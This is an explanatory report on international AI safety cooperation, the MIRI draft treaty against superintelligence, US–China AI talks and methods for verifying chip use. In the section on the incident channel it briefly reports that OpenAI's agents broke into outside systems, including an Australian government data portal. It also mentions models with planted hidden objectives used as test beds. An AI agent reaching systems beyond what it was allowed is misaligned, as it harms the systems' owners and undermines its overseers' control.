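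Supporters of MAGIC have used CERN as a model, but CERN never had the legal monopoly that MAGIC would have. CERN has machines that no single European country wanted to pay for, but American physicists competed with it for discoveries using their own accelerators. MAGIC would have no competitors to notice its mistakes, so its members would need independent evaluators with full access to its models.

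### The money compared with one company's

Anthropic alone had more than $12 billion in operating expenses last year, according to CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding*. That is about $33 million a day. The comparison below converts the British figures at the exchange rate used in the same report.

| Programme | Money | Equivalent in Anthropic's spending last year |
|---|---|---|
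| Alignment Project | £27 million | About a day |
| Extra funding for the AI Security Institute | £120 million | About five days |
| Proposed European laboratory | €10–12 billion a year | About a year, for each year of the laboratory |

Anthropic's total includes the cost of serving customers and much else besides safety, so these figures don't compare research spending alone. They still show which designs could afford to train a frontier model. The Alignment Project has far too little money, while the European laboratory might have enough, though Anthropic's costs have probably grown since. Studying a model is much cheaper. If the whole £27 million went to the first 60 projects, the average grant would be £450,000, which could pay a small team for a year or two. Governments with modest budgets should therefore spend their money on researchers and negotiate for access to models that companies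 have already trained.

### Getting access to the weights

Developers guard their model weights against competitors as well as criminals, since a stolen copy could save a rival billions in development costs. Governments guard access to models too. In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute until American officials judged them secure. The administration reversed this in October, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he was confident of testing the latest models, but he added that a country relying on foreign technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

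This dispute concerned tests before release, which don't require the weights. If the United States was willing to withhold models from a close ally with the best-funded institute of its kind, it would probably be far more reluctant to let a multinational laboratory store copies of the weights.

Researchers can work on a model without taking a copy away. They can work at the developer, as Goodfire's staff will at OpenAI, or the developer's staff can hold a second post in the joint project, an idea from *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). A developer could also accept experiments remotely, run them on its own computers and return only the results.

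For remote work, a limit on outgoing data would make theft slow. Take a model with 400 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each:

Size of the weights = 400 billion × 2 bytes = 800 gigabytes

Suppose each layer produces a list of 16,384 activations per token, also at two bytes each. Recording one layer for a 10,000-token conversation then takes:

16,384 × 2 × 10,000 bytes = about 0.33 gigabytes

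With a limit of one gigabyte a day, a researcher could record three such conversations daily, but a thief would need over two years to copy the weights, and by then the model would be obsolete. The limit wouldn't stop someone from training a cheaper model on the answers and activations, so the developer would still have to check who was requesting what.

Access of this kind works only while the developer cooperates. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab also depends on developers' cooperation. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* describes an independent non-profit with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in company commitments, largely model credits and access to restricted models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A joint programme would be safer with a contract that guaranteed access for several years and barred companies from withdrawing it after an embarrassing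 finding.

Research results can be sensitive even when the model weights are not released. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings, began partly as safety research and made chatbots much more useful. Interpretability research can also make models more useful. For example, the tool that helped Anthropic trace Claude's replies in the wrong language was useful for product quality as well as safety. Hausenloy and colleagues describe a more worrying case, in which MAGIC finds a way to get the same abilities from a smaller opaque network. Applying that method to the largest existing models might make them far more capable.

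*International Institutions for Advanced AI* suggests publishing safety findings while member states jointly own inventions with commercial value or license them cheaply. This works when a finding clearly belongs to one category. When it doesn't, a programme could promptly publish methods for detecting faults and hold back methods for training stronger models, with a committee to judge doubtful cases. The committee would make mistakes, but keeping everything secret would prevent other companies from using the safety work.

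### What rival states could share

Scientists in rival countries already work together. China overtook the UK in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025). Governments have been more cautious. Bucknall and colleagues ask whether a proposed cooperation would advance AI capabilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, reveal secrets, or give someone a chance to do harm, for example by planting a backdoor (a hidden way to bypass security) in shared software.

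Bucknall and colleagues judge verification to be one of the easier areas for joint research. A method for confirming how much computation a training run used doesn't make the model any better. Inspectors could learn too much about a data centre, but the parties can restrict what inspectors see. The Open Skies Treaty did this for surveillance flights by limiting the resolution of the cameras. A rival might also build a flaw into the verification tools that let it fake compliance, so Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying people to find faults.

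Shared protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident, are also fairly safe because they mostly consist of what both sides already know. Countries could agree on standards for protecting model weights without revealing their own defences. As a precedent, in the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The United States benefited because Soviet weapons became harder to set off by accident.

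Shared computers are riskier, since a cluster that runs safety experiments can also train a dangerous model. Sharing tests of dangerous abilities carries a similar risk, because a good test of biological skills gives a developer a score to aim for, and techniques for bringing out a model's best performance can directly make it more useful. Bucknall and colleagues don't rule out cooperation on tests, but suggest less sensitive subjects, such as whether a model produces false or biased content.

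The four areas don't include interpretability as a separate topic, but applying the same questions to it suggests a reasonable division of labour. American and Chinese researchers could develop interpretability methods on open models, publish the methods and then apply them privately to their own countries' closed models, so neither side would see the other's weights. Each country would benefit if the other became less likely to release a model with a hidden objective, although both might also learn how to make better models.

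Rivals can also agree on research priorities without doing the research together. Researchers from 11 countries, including the United States and China, took part in the Singapore Consensus of May 2025. It divides safety research into building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and monitoring and controlling them after deployment. The UN has since set up a scientific panel of 40 researchers, which published its first assessment of AI in July 2026. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, Finlay (2026) calls for closer links between the panel, the Singapore Consensus and the network of institutes. This would reduce duplication, but the research would still need funding.

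### CERN and the Human Genome Project

Eleven countries signed the agreement that set up CERN in 1952, for research "of a purely fundamental nature", according to Time's *We Can Prevent AI Disaster Like We Prevented Nuclear Catastrophe*. The laboratory formally came into being in 1954. By 2009, nearly 9,000 physicists took part in its experiments, according to *The Black Hole Case* (2009). CERN worked largely because physicists needed a machine too expensive for one country, and because its findings had little immediate military or commercial value, so members could publish nearly everything without giving a competitor an advantage. Members commit to funding the laboratory for at least seven years, so it can plan equipment that takes a decade to build.

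Political disputes affect which countries take part in joint research. CERN suspended Russia's observer status after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and ended its cooperation agreement with the country in 2024. An AI laboratory would face such disputes more often, because its work could be useful in a conflict.

The Human Genome Project ran from 1990 to 2003 without a central laboratory. Twenty centres in six countries, including the United States and China, divided up the genome and sequenced their parts. They could combine their work because they agreed on an accuracy standard of no more than one error in 10,000 letters of DNA. From 1996 they also agreed to publish new sequences within 24 hours, which stopped any centre from hoarding its results. The private company Celera began a rival effort in 1998, and the public centres sped up.

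Interpretability is more like sequencing in that many small teams can work in parallel on different models and methods. They would need their own version of the accuracy standard, such as a set of models with planted objectives on which every team reports its success rate. Quick publication would suit most of this work too.

Unlike the human genome, frontier models change every few months and belong to companies that can refuse access. If a programme spent five years mapping one model, nobody would still be using that model by the end. It would do better to fund methods that carry over from one model to the next, and to test them on new models as they are released.

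A third project, the ITER fusion reactor in France, shows the risk of sharing hardware. Its members pooled money for a machine that no country would build alone, but Bucknall and colleagues note that it is nine years behind schedule and that private start-ups are on track to overtake it. A shared AI data centre with ITER's delays would be two generations out of date before it opened, because AI chips last about four years on average.

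### How research results gain force

A developer can ignore even a cheap and reliable test for deception until somebody with power over the developer adopts it.

Research findings usually enter regulation through technical standards. A NIST task group is writing "zero drafts", thorough early versions of standards for testing AI systems, which then go to the private organisations that write formal standards. Those standards remain voluntary until a law or contract refers to them. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to explain how their safety frameworks incorporate national and international standards. The EU's AI Act requires evaluations of the riskiest models to reflect the state of the art, so when researchers prove that a new test works better, developers may have to adopt it without new legislation.

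Governments can also set conditions when they license or buy AI systems. A public laboratory could license its models only to companies that admit outside evaluators, and a ministry could refuse to buy a system whose developer hadn't run an agreed test. Research grants give governments less influence over developers. The Alignment Project can set conditions for the scientists it pays, but OpenAI donated to the fund without having to change how it develops models.

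Courts could also push developers to use safety tests, though more slowly. If independent scientists had published a $10,000 test that would have revealed a fault, a developer sued for negligence would struggle to explain why it hadn't used it. A secret or very expensive method would help the victim's case much less, which is another reason for a joint programme to publish its work and make its tools cheap.

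Regulators could also make a research method mandatory too early. A law written in 2024 might have required sparse autoencoders, which simpler probes have since matched or beaten on practical tasks. A rule should instead set a minimum success rate for detecting faults planted in models, and let developers use any method that achieves it.

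## What an international treaty would require

A country can require its own developers to run a good safety test, but not developers in rival countries. A treaty could bind those developers through their own governments if states agreed on what to promise one another. Proposals differ mainly in the central promise states would make. The last column of the table applies each promise to Heron, the imaginary model whose filters a novice could bypass to get help with growing a dangerous virus.

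| Central obligation | What each state promises | What would happen to Heron |
|---|---|---|
| Forbid superintelligence | Nobody on its territory will build one | Nothing, unless Heron counts as a step towards superintelligence |
| Cap training compute | Nobody will train a model above a set number of FLOP | The developer could never have trained it |
| Ban certain uses | Nobody will use AI for listed purposes, such as making biological weapons | The government must prevent the misuse, and perhaps the release |
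| Require common tests | No model comes out until it passes agreed safety tests | It waits until the developer fixes the filters |
| Share information | It will warn the others about dangers and accidents | Other countries hear about the problem, and the release can go ahead |

The stricter commitments work poorly alone. A ban on superintelligence would be almost impossible to apply, because nobody can tell beforehand which training run would produce it. A compute cap is easy to apply, but it stops harmless large models and misses dangerous small ones. The most detailed draft treaty therefore combines a ban with a cap and adds other obligations to support them.

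### A draft treaty against superintelligence

The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, published the draft in November 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* outlines its fifteen articles. MIRI has long warned that superintelligence could wipe out humanity, and it believes catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds a superhuman AI with present methods. Readers who think such a catastrophe is unlikely will find much of the draft disproportionate.

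Article I of the draft treaty forbids states to develop superintelligence or let anyone in their jurisdiction do so. Article II defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that, so the draft presumes that anyone who breaks the limits on training without permission is trying to build a superintelligence, whatever they say they are doing.

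The limits themselves are low:

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No oversight |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | The state reports the run in advance, and inspectors must approve it |
| Over 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden |
| Over 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model | Forbidden |

Under the cap, the developer of the 400-billion-parameter model from the first section would have to stop training after about 417 billion of its 15 trillion tokens, or about 3%. Developers could keep running their existing models but could not improve them much.

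For training runs in the middle band, an American and a Chinese inspector would both have to be at the site and approve the run in writing. An American university would fall in this band if it trained a model with 20 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, which takes 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP. The Chinese inspector could refuse to approve that run, as an American inspector could for a run in Shanghai. The developer would have to hand over its code, give supervised access to its data and use only training methods from an approved list. The treaty's technical body could make exceptions for safety tests, medical systems and self-driving cars.

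### Chips and research

A foreign government can see few signs of AI training, so the draft treaty mainly controls the hardware. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines TSMC needs to make the most advanced chips. A treaty body could watch these few companies much more easily than it could watch every programmer.

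Each state would have 120 days to find every cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s (roughly $500,000 worth in 2025) and gather the chips in facilities open to inspection. Large data centres could stay where they are, under private ownership. States would update their register of chips every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any. A factory that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips, and countries outside the treaty normally wouldn't get chips or the equipment to make them.

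The figure of 16 chips follows from the compute thresholds. Running at half their peak speed with low-precision (8-bit) numbers, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second. They would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week but need two years to reach 10^24. A small company could therefore do modest training without telling anyone, but illegal training on the same hardware would be very slow.

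That calculation holds only if training methods stay the same. The draft uses an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year. At that rate:

Compute needed after t years = 10^24 ÷ 3^t

After four years, training a model as capable as the best one the treaty allows today would take only 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP, or about nine days on the 16 unregistered chips. The treaty body would have to keep lowering its thresholds until it was inspecting ordinary home computers. A single discovery could also reduce the compute needed by as much as years of ordinary progress would. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, is thought to have cut it by a factor of about seven.

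The draft therefore also restricts research, which its drafters concede is normally a bad idea. Article VIII covers better ways to train general-purpose AI, methods for spreading training over many small sites, and more efficient AI chips. The treaty body would decide which of this research states must monitor and which nobody may carry out, fund, teach or publish. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal. The drafters cite a precedent in the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapon design secret from the moment anyone produced it, even outside the government.

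The boundary would be harder to draw for AI because safety research often also makes models more useful. For example, a committee that applied Article VIII in advance could reasonably have banned reinforcement learning from human feedback.

### Who would run the treaty

An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would decide by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body under it would keep the register of chips, approve training methods, test models and classify research. In an emergency, the Body's director could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

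A double veto is probably the only arrangement that both governments would consider, but it makes the treaty hard to tighten. If algorithms improve despite the research ban and one government refuses to lower the threshold, the old one remains in force while the danger grows. The draft would work better if the threshold fell automatically on a fixed schedule unless both governments agreed to stop it.

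Other countries would join under rules that two states had written. The draft leaves open who else might sit on the Council. It also has to deal with Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips but which few governments recognise as a state. Taiwan isn't a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), yet it lets inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) into its nuclear facilities under an agreement with the agency and the United States. The drafters suggest a similar arrangement for chips.

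Members would hold a review conference every three years. A state could withdraw with twelve months' notice, compared with three months under the NPT, and during that year the other members could act to make sure it didn't keep the means to build a superintelligence. The draft also authorises sanctions and, as a last resort, attacks on facilities where people are trying to build one.

### What the drafters concede

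The drafters admit that no government was ready to sign such a treaty when they wrote it. They expect the halt might have to last for decades, because they want methods for aligning AI to succeed for many years before anyone lifts it. People would keep today's AI services but forgo whatever more capable models might have offered, including medical research. A government could also abuse the power to monitor data centres and researchers. The drafters reply that a company or state with sole control of a superintelligence would have far more power than any inspector. That is true if superintelligence is close, but it is less reassuring to people who expect the surveillance to happen and doubt that superintelligence will be built.

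In 2025 the drafters thought existing models weren't obviously capable enough to do much AI research themselves, so inspectors would mostly need to check whether chips were training new ones. They warned that if models could automate that research, a treaty would also have to control what models do when they run. The 2025 assumption is now out of date, because models lead a substantial share of AI research at Anthropic. If a treaty let every existing model keep running unsupervised, anyone with enough chips could do a great deal of forbidden research. To prevent this, inspectors would need to know what thousands of running agents were working on, which is much more intrusive than measuring training compute.

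MIRI doesn't expect states to accept all this at once and suggests a gradual path:

1. The United States and China jointly promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Each begins to track chips and research at home.
2. Senior AI and cybersecurity officials set up secure channels. The two countries tell each other about their most consequential systems and give notice of major training runs.
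3. They negotiate limits on training and test ways of checking them together.
4. They turn the limits into a binding agreement, which other countries join.

For a government that doubts the danger, this path is more useful than the fifteen articles. The first two steps would be worth taking even if superintelligence is decades away, because they would also reduce the risk of a conflict over an ordinary hacking incident.

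### An agency, certificates or red lines

In 2023, OpenAI's leaders proposed an international authority modelled on the IAEA, which would be milder than MIRI's draft. It would oversee only projects above a threshold of capability or compute, and leave smaller companies and open-source projects alone. Individual countries would decide questions such as what an AI may say. The proposal offers governments much more than MIRI's draft does because development could continue. But it relies on standards for when a system is safe enough, and evaluators still have no common standard for this.

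Supporters of the comparison with the IAEA seldom mention that the NPT treats countries unequally. Countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and to accept inspections, while the five recognised nuclear powers kept theirs and never had to accept inspections on the same terms. An AI agency that followed this pattern would inspect countries such as Brazil and Kenya but exempt the United States and China, where most of the danger lies. It would be useful only if those two countries accepted inspections on the same terms as other countries.

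Another group of researchers, led by Robert Trager, suggested in 2023 that an international body should certify countries instead of inspecting companies. They modeled this on civil aviation, where a UN agency audits each country's aviation authority and leaves it to supervise the airlines. A country whose AI rules met the agreed standard would get a certificate. Members would not import products that relied on AI from uncertified countries or export chips to those countries. This would require far fewer international inspectors and let each country keep its own regulator. The United States would be unlikely to qualify today because it has no federal statute on frontier models. If Congress passed a law like the SAFE AI Act, an American regulator could apply the international standard without foreign officials inspecting laboratories.

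The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which more than 200 prominent people signed in September 2025, asks governments to agree to prohibit certain AI uses and behaviors. Its examples include AI control of nuclear weapons, mass surveillance, helping to build weapons of mass destruction, and systems that copy themselves without human permission. Many governments already agree in principle on some of these prohibitions, so negotiators might make more progress on them than on a cap on compute.

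A red line needs wording precise enough to establish whether a state has crossed it. A ban on using AI to make biological weapons would add little to the Biological Weapons Convention, which has banned those weapons since 1975. A ban on releasing models that can guide a novice through making one would add a lot, but the parties would have to negotiate common safety tests, including who counts as a novice and how hard an attacker may try to bypass the filters. The Global Call also asks for robust enforcement, and set the end of 2026 as its deadline. With less than a month left, governments have not agreed on such a treaty.

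### What international bodies have agreed

One binding treaty on AI exists, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the EU were among the first to sign, though a signature alone doesn't bind a country to the whole text. Parties must ensure that AI systems are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout their use, and that people whose rights a system violates have a remedy. Each must also consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban.

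The Convention, which China hasn't signed, doesn't limit how capable a model may become. It excludes national defence, doesn't oblige states to apply it to national security, and mostly leaves out research and development. States can choose how to apply its principles to private companies. A developer could train a model far more capable than any that exists today without putting its government in breach.

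The United Nations has chosen to inform governments before trying to bind them. In August 2025 the General Assembly created its scientific panel and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, neither of which can require a company or a state to do anything. The panel's reports must be relevant to policy without prescribing it, and the panel does not cover military AI. The Dialogue gives smaller countries a place to speak, which a deal between the United States and China would not.

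The Trump administration opposes anything stronger from the UN. At the APEC summit in Shenzhen in November, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He has been more willing to make agreements directly with Xi Jinping.

### The dialogue between the United States and China

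The first of these arrangements came in November 2024, before Trump's return, when Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The short statement covers only that decision. It doesn't stop either military from using AI to detect missiles or advise commanders, even though a false alarm from such a system might lead a human to make the wrong choice.

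Trump and Xi discussed AI at a summit in May 2026. By July, officials were planning the first American–Chinese AI talks of Trump's presidency, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Negotiators held the talks during trade consultations shortly before Xi's visit to Washington. The official Chinese account, in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), called the exchanges candid and constructive.

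The Washington summit then produced two agreements on AI, which both governments announced on 26 September. They agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on risks and benefits (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

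The incident channel addresses the danger that one government could mistake an AI agent's unintended intrusion for a deliberate attack. OpenAI's agents had already broken into outside systems, including an Australian government data portal. If American AI agents did the same to a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing would have to decide quickly whether China was under attack. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche notes that it is unclear how either government would persuade the other that such an intrusion wasn't deliberate.

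A phone line would help only a little with this, since a government that had launched an attack would also call it an accident. The caller would need to give the other side usable information, such as the addresses the agents were working from, so that Chinese engineers could block those addresses and see whether the intrusion stopped. The published statements don't require this. They also don't define an incident. The investor Stephen Wu asked whether the term would include a stolen model or a market crash, and who would answer at each end.

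### What Shenzhen added

Before the APEC summit of 18 and 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. He wanted the talks to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Joint work on tests would be a modest step towards common standards, but it carries the risk, described earlier, that a good test of dangerous abilities also helps developers improve those abilities.

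In the main announcement afterwards, Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The agreement goes well beyond the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, if both sides mean the same thing by it.

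VOA found no written statement from the talks that mentioned the agreement between Trump and Xi to keep humans in charge of military AI. The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned keeping AI under human control but not limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. That report also raises the question of whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each strike. If approving the operation were enough, an officer would count as "involved" even if a machine then chose several hundred targets. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the other could check that the rule was being followed.

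Trump also changed his position on AI rules in general. On 19 November he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted reasonable rules, according to The Standard's *Trump says he and China's Xi want moderate AI rules*. The next day he announced that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails" because the technology "may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what the guardrails would contain or when officials would negotiate them. Reports of the Shenzhen meeting describe a conversation between the two leaders but mention no separate session of the dialogue.

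On 16 November, two days before the summit began, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists these curbs among the things that could strain relations after the summit. They also make it harder to persuade China to accept a treaty like MIRI's. Under such a treaty, China would have to declare its chips to a body on which the United States has a veto, while the United States is limiting China's access to chips to hold it back.

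### Confidence-building and arms control

The channel, the dialogue and the statements on human control are what diplomats would call confidence-building measures, which reduce the chance that one state misreads another. Arms control, by contrast, limits what a state may build, own or test, usually by setting a numerical cap, and gives the other side some way to check compliance.

In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed both to improve communication and to restrict nuclear testing. In June they agreed to set up the hotline between Washington and Moscow, which did not limit how many weapons either could build. In August they signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. It permitted underground tests, largely because those were difficult to detect. The two countries did not agree to cap their long-range missile launchers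 until 1972.

Nothing that Trump and Xi have announced is arms control by this standard. Their announcements do not require any American or Chinese developer to train a smaller model, delay a release or admit an inspector. The rule on military operations would restrict how the armed forces use AI, but it has no agreed text and no way to verify compliance. The Brookings researcher Kyle Chan told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

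Confidence-building can still prepare the way for limits. In MIRI's sequence, the incident channel belongs to the second step. The two governments have so far skipped most of the first, since they haven't jointly promised not to use AI in attacks on each other's infrastructure or agreed to announce major training runs. A 1988 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is a useful model. It required each country to give the other at least 24 hours' notice before launching a long-range ballistic missile. Neither had to give up any missiles, but the agreement made an unexpected launch much more informative.

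A similar agreement to give notice of training runs would require little of either country, and they could begin with runs so large that the other side probably already knows about the data centre. They would have to settle what counts as one run, how to measure its compute and whether to include the compute used to generate synthetic data for it. Any later cap would need the same definitions. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, and an agreement to exchange notices would be more useful than another general statement about human control.

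## How compliance with a treaty could be checked

If the United States and China exchanged notices of their training runs, each would have to trust the other to report them all. A cap on training would require more than trust, because a government that secretly ignored it could build a large lead while its rival held back. Inspectors would have to establish that each country uses its declared chips as it claims and has no undeclared ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that such a system is only about as strong as its weakest part, since a country that cheats will look for the easiest check to evade.

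### Why verification starts with chips

Most of what goes into a model is easy to hide, because code, data and finished weights fit on hard drives. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), whose title refers to a language model, proposed monitoring the chips used to train models instead, and much of the later work builds on that idea. Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem, because the same centrifuges can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, so they monitor how countries use the equipment.

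Few companies can make advanced AI chips. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the supply chain depends on TSMC, ASML, and the only three producers of the fast memory these chips need, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Large clusters are also hard to hide. Ten thousand H100s draw about 10 megawatts around the clock and need cooling equipment that is visible in satellite images.

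A frontier training run also needs a great many chips at once. In practice an H100 might perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, about 40% of its peak speed. A day has 86,400 seconds, so:

One chip-day = 4 × 10^14 × 86,400 = about 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP

Chip-days for a run of 10^26 FLOP = 10^26 ÷ (3.5 × 10^19) = about 2.9 million

That is 29 days on 100,000 chips but nearly 8 years on 1,000. The 16 chips that MIRI's draft treaty leaves unmonitored would produce about 2 × 10^23 FLOP in a year, so they would take five years to reach the draft's cap of 10^24. (The earlier figure of two years assumed faster, 8-bit arithmetic.)

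The table applies the same calculation to hidden clusters of different sizes, with Koopmanschap and Barten's descriptions of the smaller ones.

| H100s | Power | What an outsider could see | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | A very large cooling plant | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers beside an oddly small building | 3 days | 9.5 months |
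| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A shipping container with ordinary air conditioning | 9.5 months | 79 years |

A treaty that capped training at 10^26 FLOP could still work if a few clusters of 1,000 chips went undiscovered, but a single cluster of that size could exceed MIRI's lower cap within a month.

Inspectors would combine several methods, only some of which are ready.

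| Method | What it could reveal | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chips from the factory | Chips that have gone missing | Feasible for new chips, but no worldwide register exists |
| Satellite images and power records | Large undeclared data centres | Usable above about 10 MW |
| Site inspections | Missing chips and hidden rooms | Usable now |
| Logs, re-run samples and network monitors | Forbidden training in a declared data centre | Partly demonstrated, but not against a determined cheat |
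| Devices built into chips | Forbidden work on any chip that has them | Years of development needed |
| Intelligence, interviews and whistleblowers | Any kind of breach | Usable now, with unknown reliability |

### Counting chips from the factory

A register would follow each chip from the factory to its destruction and record every sale and move. Inspectors wouldn't have to see every chip. Suppose a country has registered a million chips and secretly moved 1% of them to a hidden site. The inspectors choose 300 entries at random and ask to see those chips:

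Chance of choosing at least one missing chip = 1 − 0.99^300 = about 95%

A country could try to show inspectors one chip in place of another by copying the label. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) notes that someone might be able to forge the serial numbers on chips and racks. A chip that proves its identity with a secret digital key would be harder to imitate.

The chips already in use are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research group Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China as a whole. The remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. If one government somehow held them all in one cluster,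 it could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in three days.

### What smuggling shows about tracing chips

American export controls are a real-world test of chip tracing, because the United States has tried since 2022 to keep the most advanced chips out of China. On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted to a Senate committee that smugglers had taken computers containing Nvidia chips into China. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) quotes him as saying that this happened "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer". Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, which sell servers containing them to data centres and cloud companies, so it may never deal with the final user.

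Chip smuggling could be large enough to matter for a treaty. Fortune (2026) reported that in March 2026 prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to send servers to China through a sham company. He has pleaded not guilty. If each chip and its share of the server cost $40,000, $2.5 billion would buy over 60,000 chips, enough to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about seven weeks. By comparison, the US Department of Justice announced that authorities had seized just over $50 million in Nvidia technology and cash in Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation into another smuggling network.

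Inspections have not established whether Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that acquired nearly $2 billion of Nvidia products, sent chips to China. In September 2024 an American official visited its data centre in Malaysia and found some of the Nvidia equipment still in its original boxes, according to a New York Times report summarised in *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا*. US officials worried that the company would ship this equipment elsewhere after the visit, and suspected that some chips had already gone to China, but they had no conclusive proof.

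Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, after someone blocked its attempts to inspect some shipments. American agents and Singaporean officials then checked a site and interviewed the company's chief executive, according to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its 'no sell'*. But a Malaysian subsidiary reportedly kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight more months. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* reports that Nvidia says it had the Commerce Department's permission.

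The department put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist only on 23 November 2026, as *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports. Megaspeed says it complies with export law, and Nvidia has found no proof that it smuggled chips. Investigators have had two years and help from the manufacturer and the Singaporean authorities, but they have still not shown publicly whether any of the chips went to China.

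A treaty would make some of this easier, because China would have to admit inspectors to its data centres. American officials now have to trace chips to a country that won't help them. But under a treaty the government itself might be hiding the chips, whereas smugglers are usually private companies trying to avoid their own or a foreign government. China would also have to declare chips that reached it illegally, which it may not do unless the United States promises not to use the declarations to prosecute suppliers.

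### Checking a chip's location

Congress may soon pass the Chip Security Act, which would have the Commerce Department require exporters to have a way to track or monitor the advanced chips they send abroad. By 4 December, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the Act to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

The most promising method uses the delay in a signal. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes how a trusted server at a known location contacts the chip, which replies with proof of its identity. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 km per second, so:

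Greatest possible distance = reply time × 200,000 km per second ÷ 2

A chip that replies to a server within 5 milliseconds is at most 500 km away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from Singapore, would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a server there. The chip's owner can't make the signal travel faster, but could disconnect the chip, or extract its secret key and use it on a machine near the server to answer instead.

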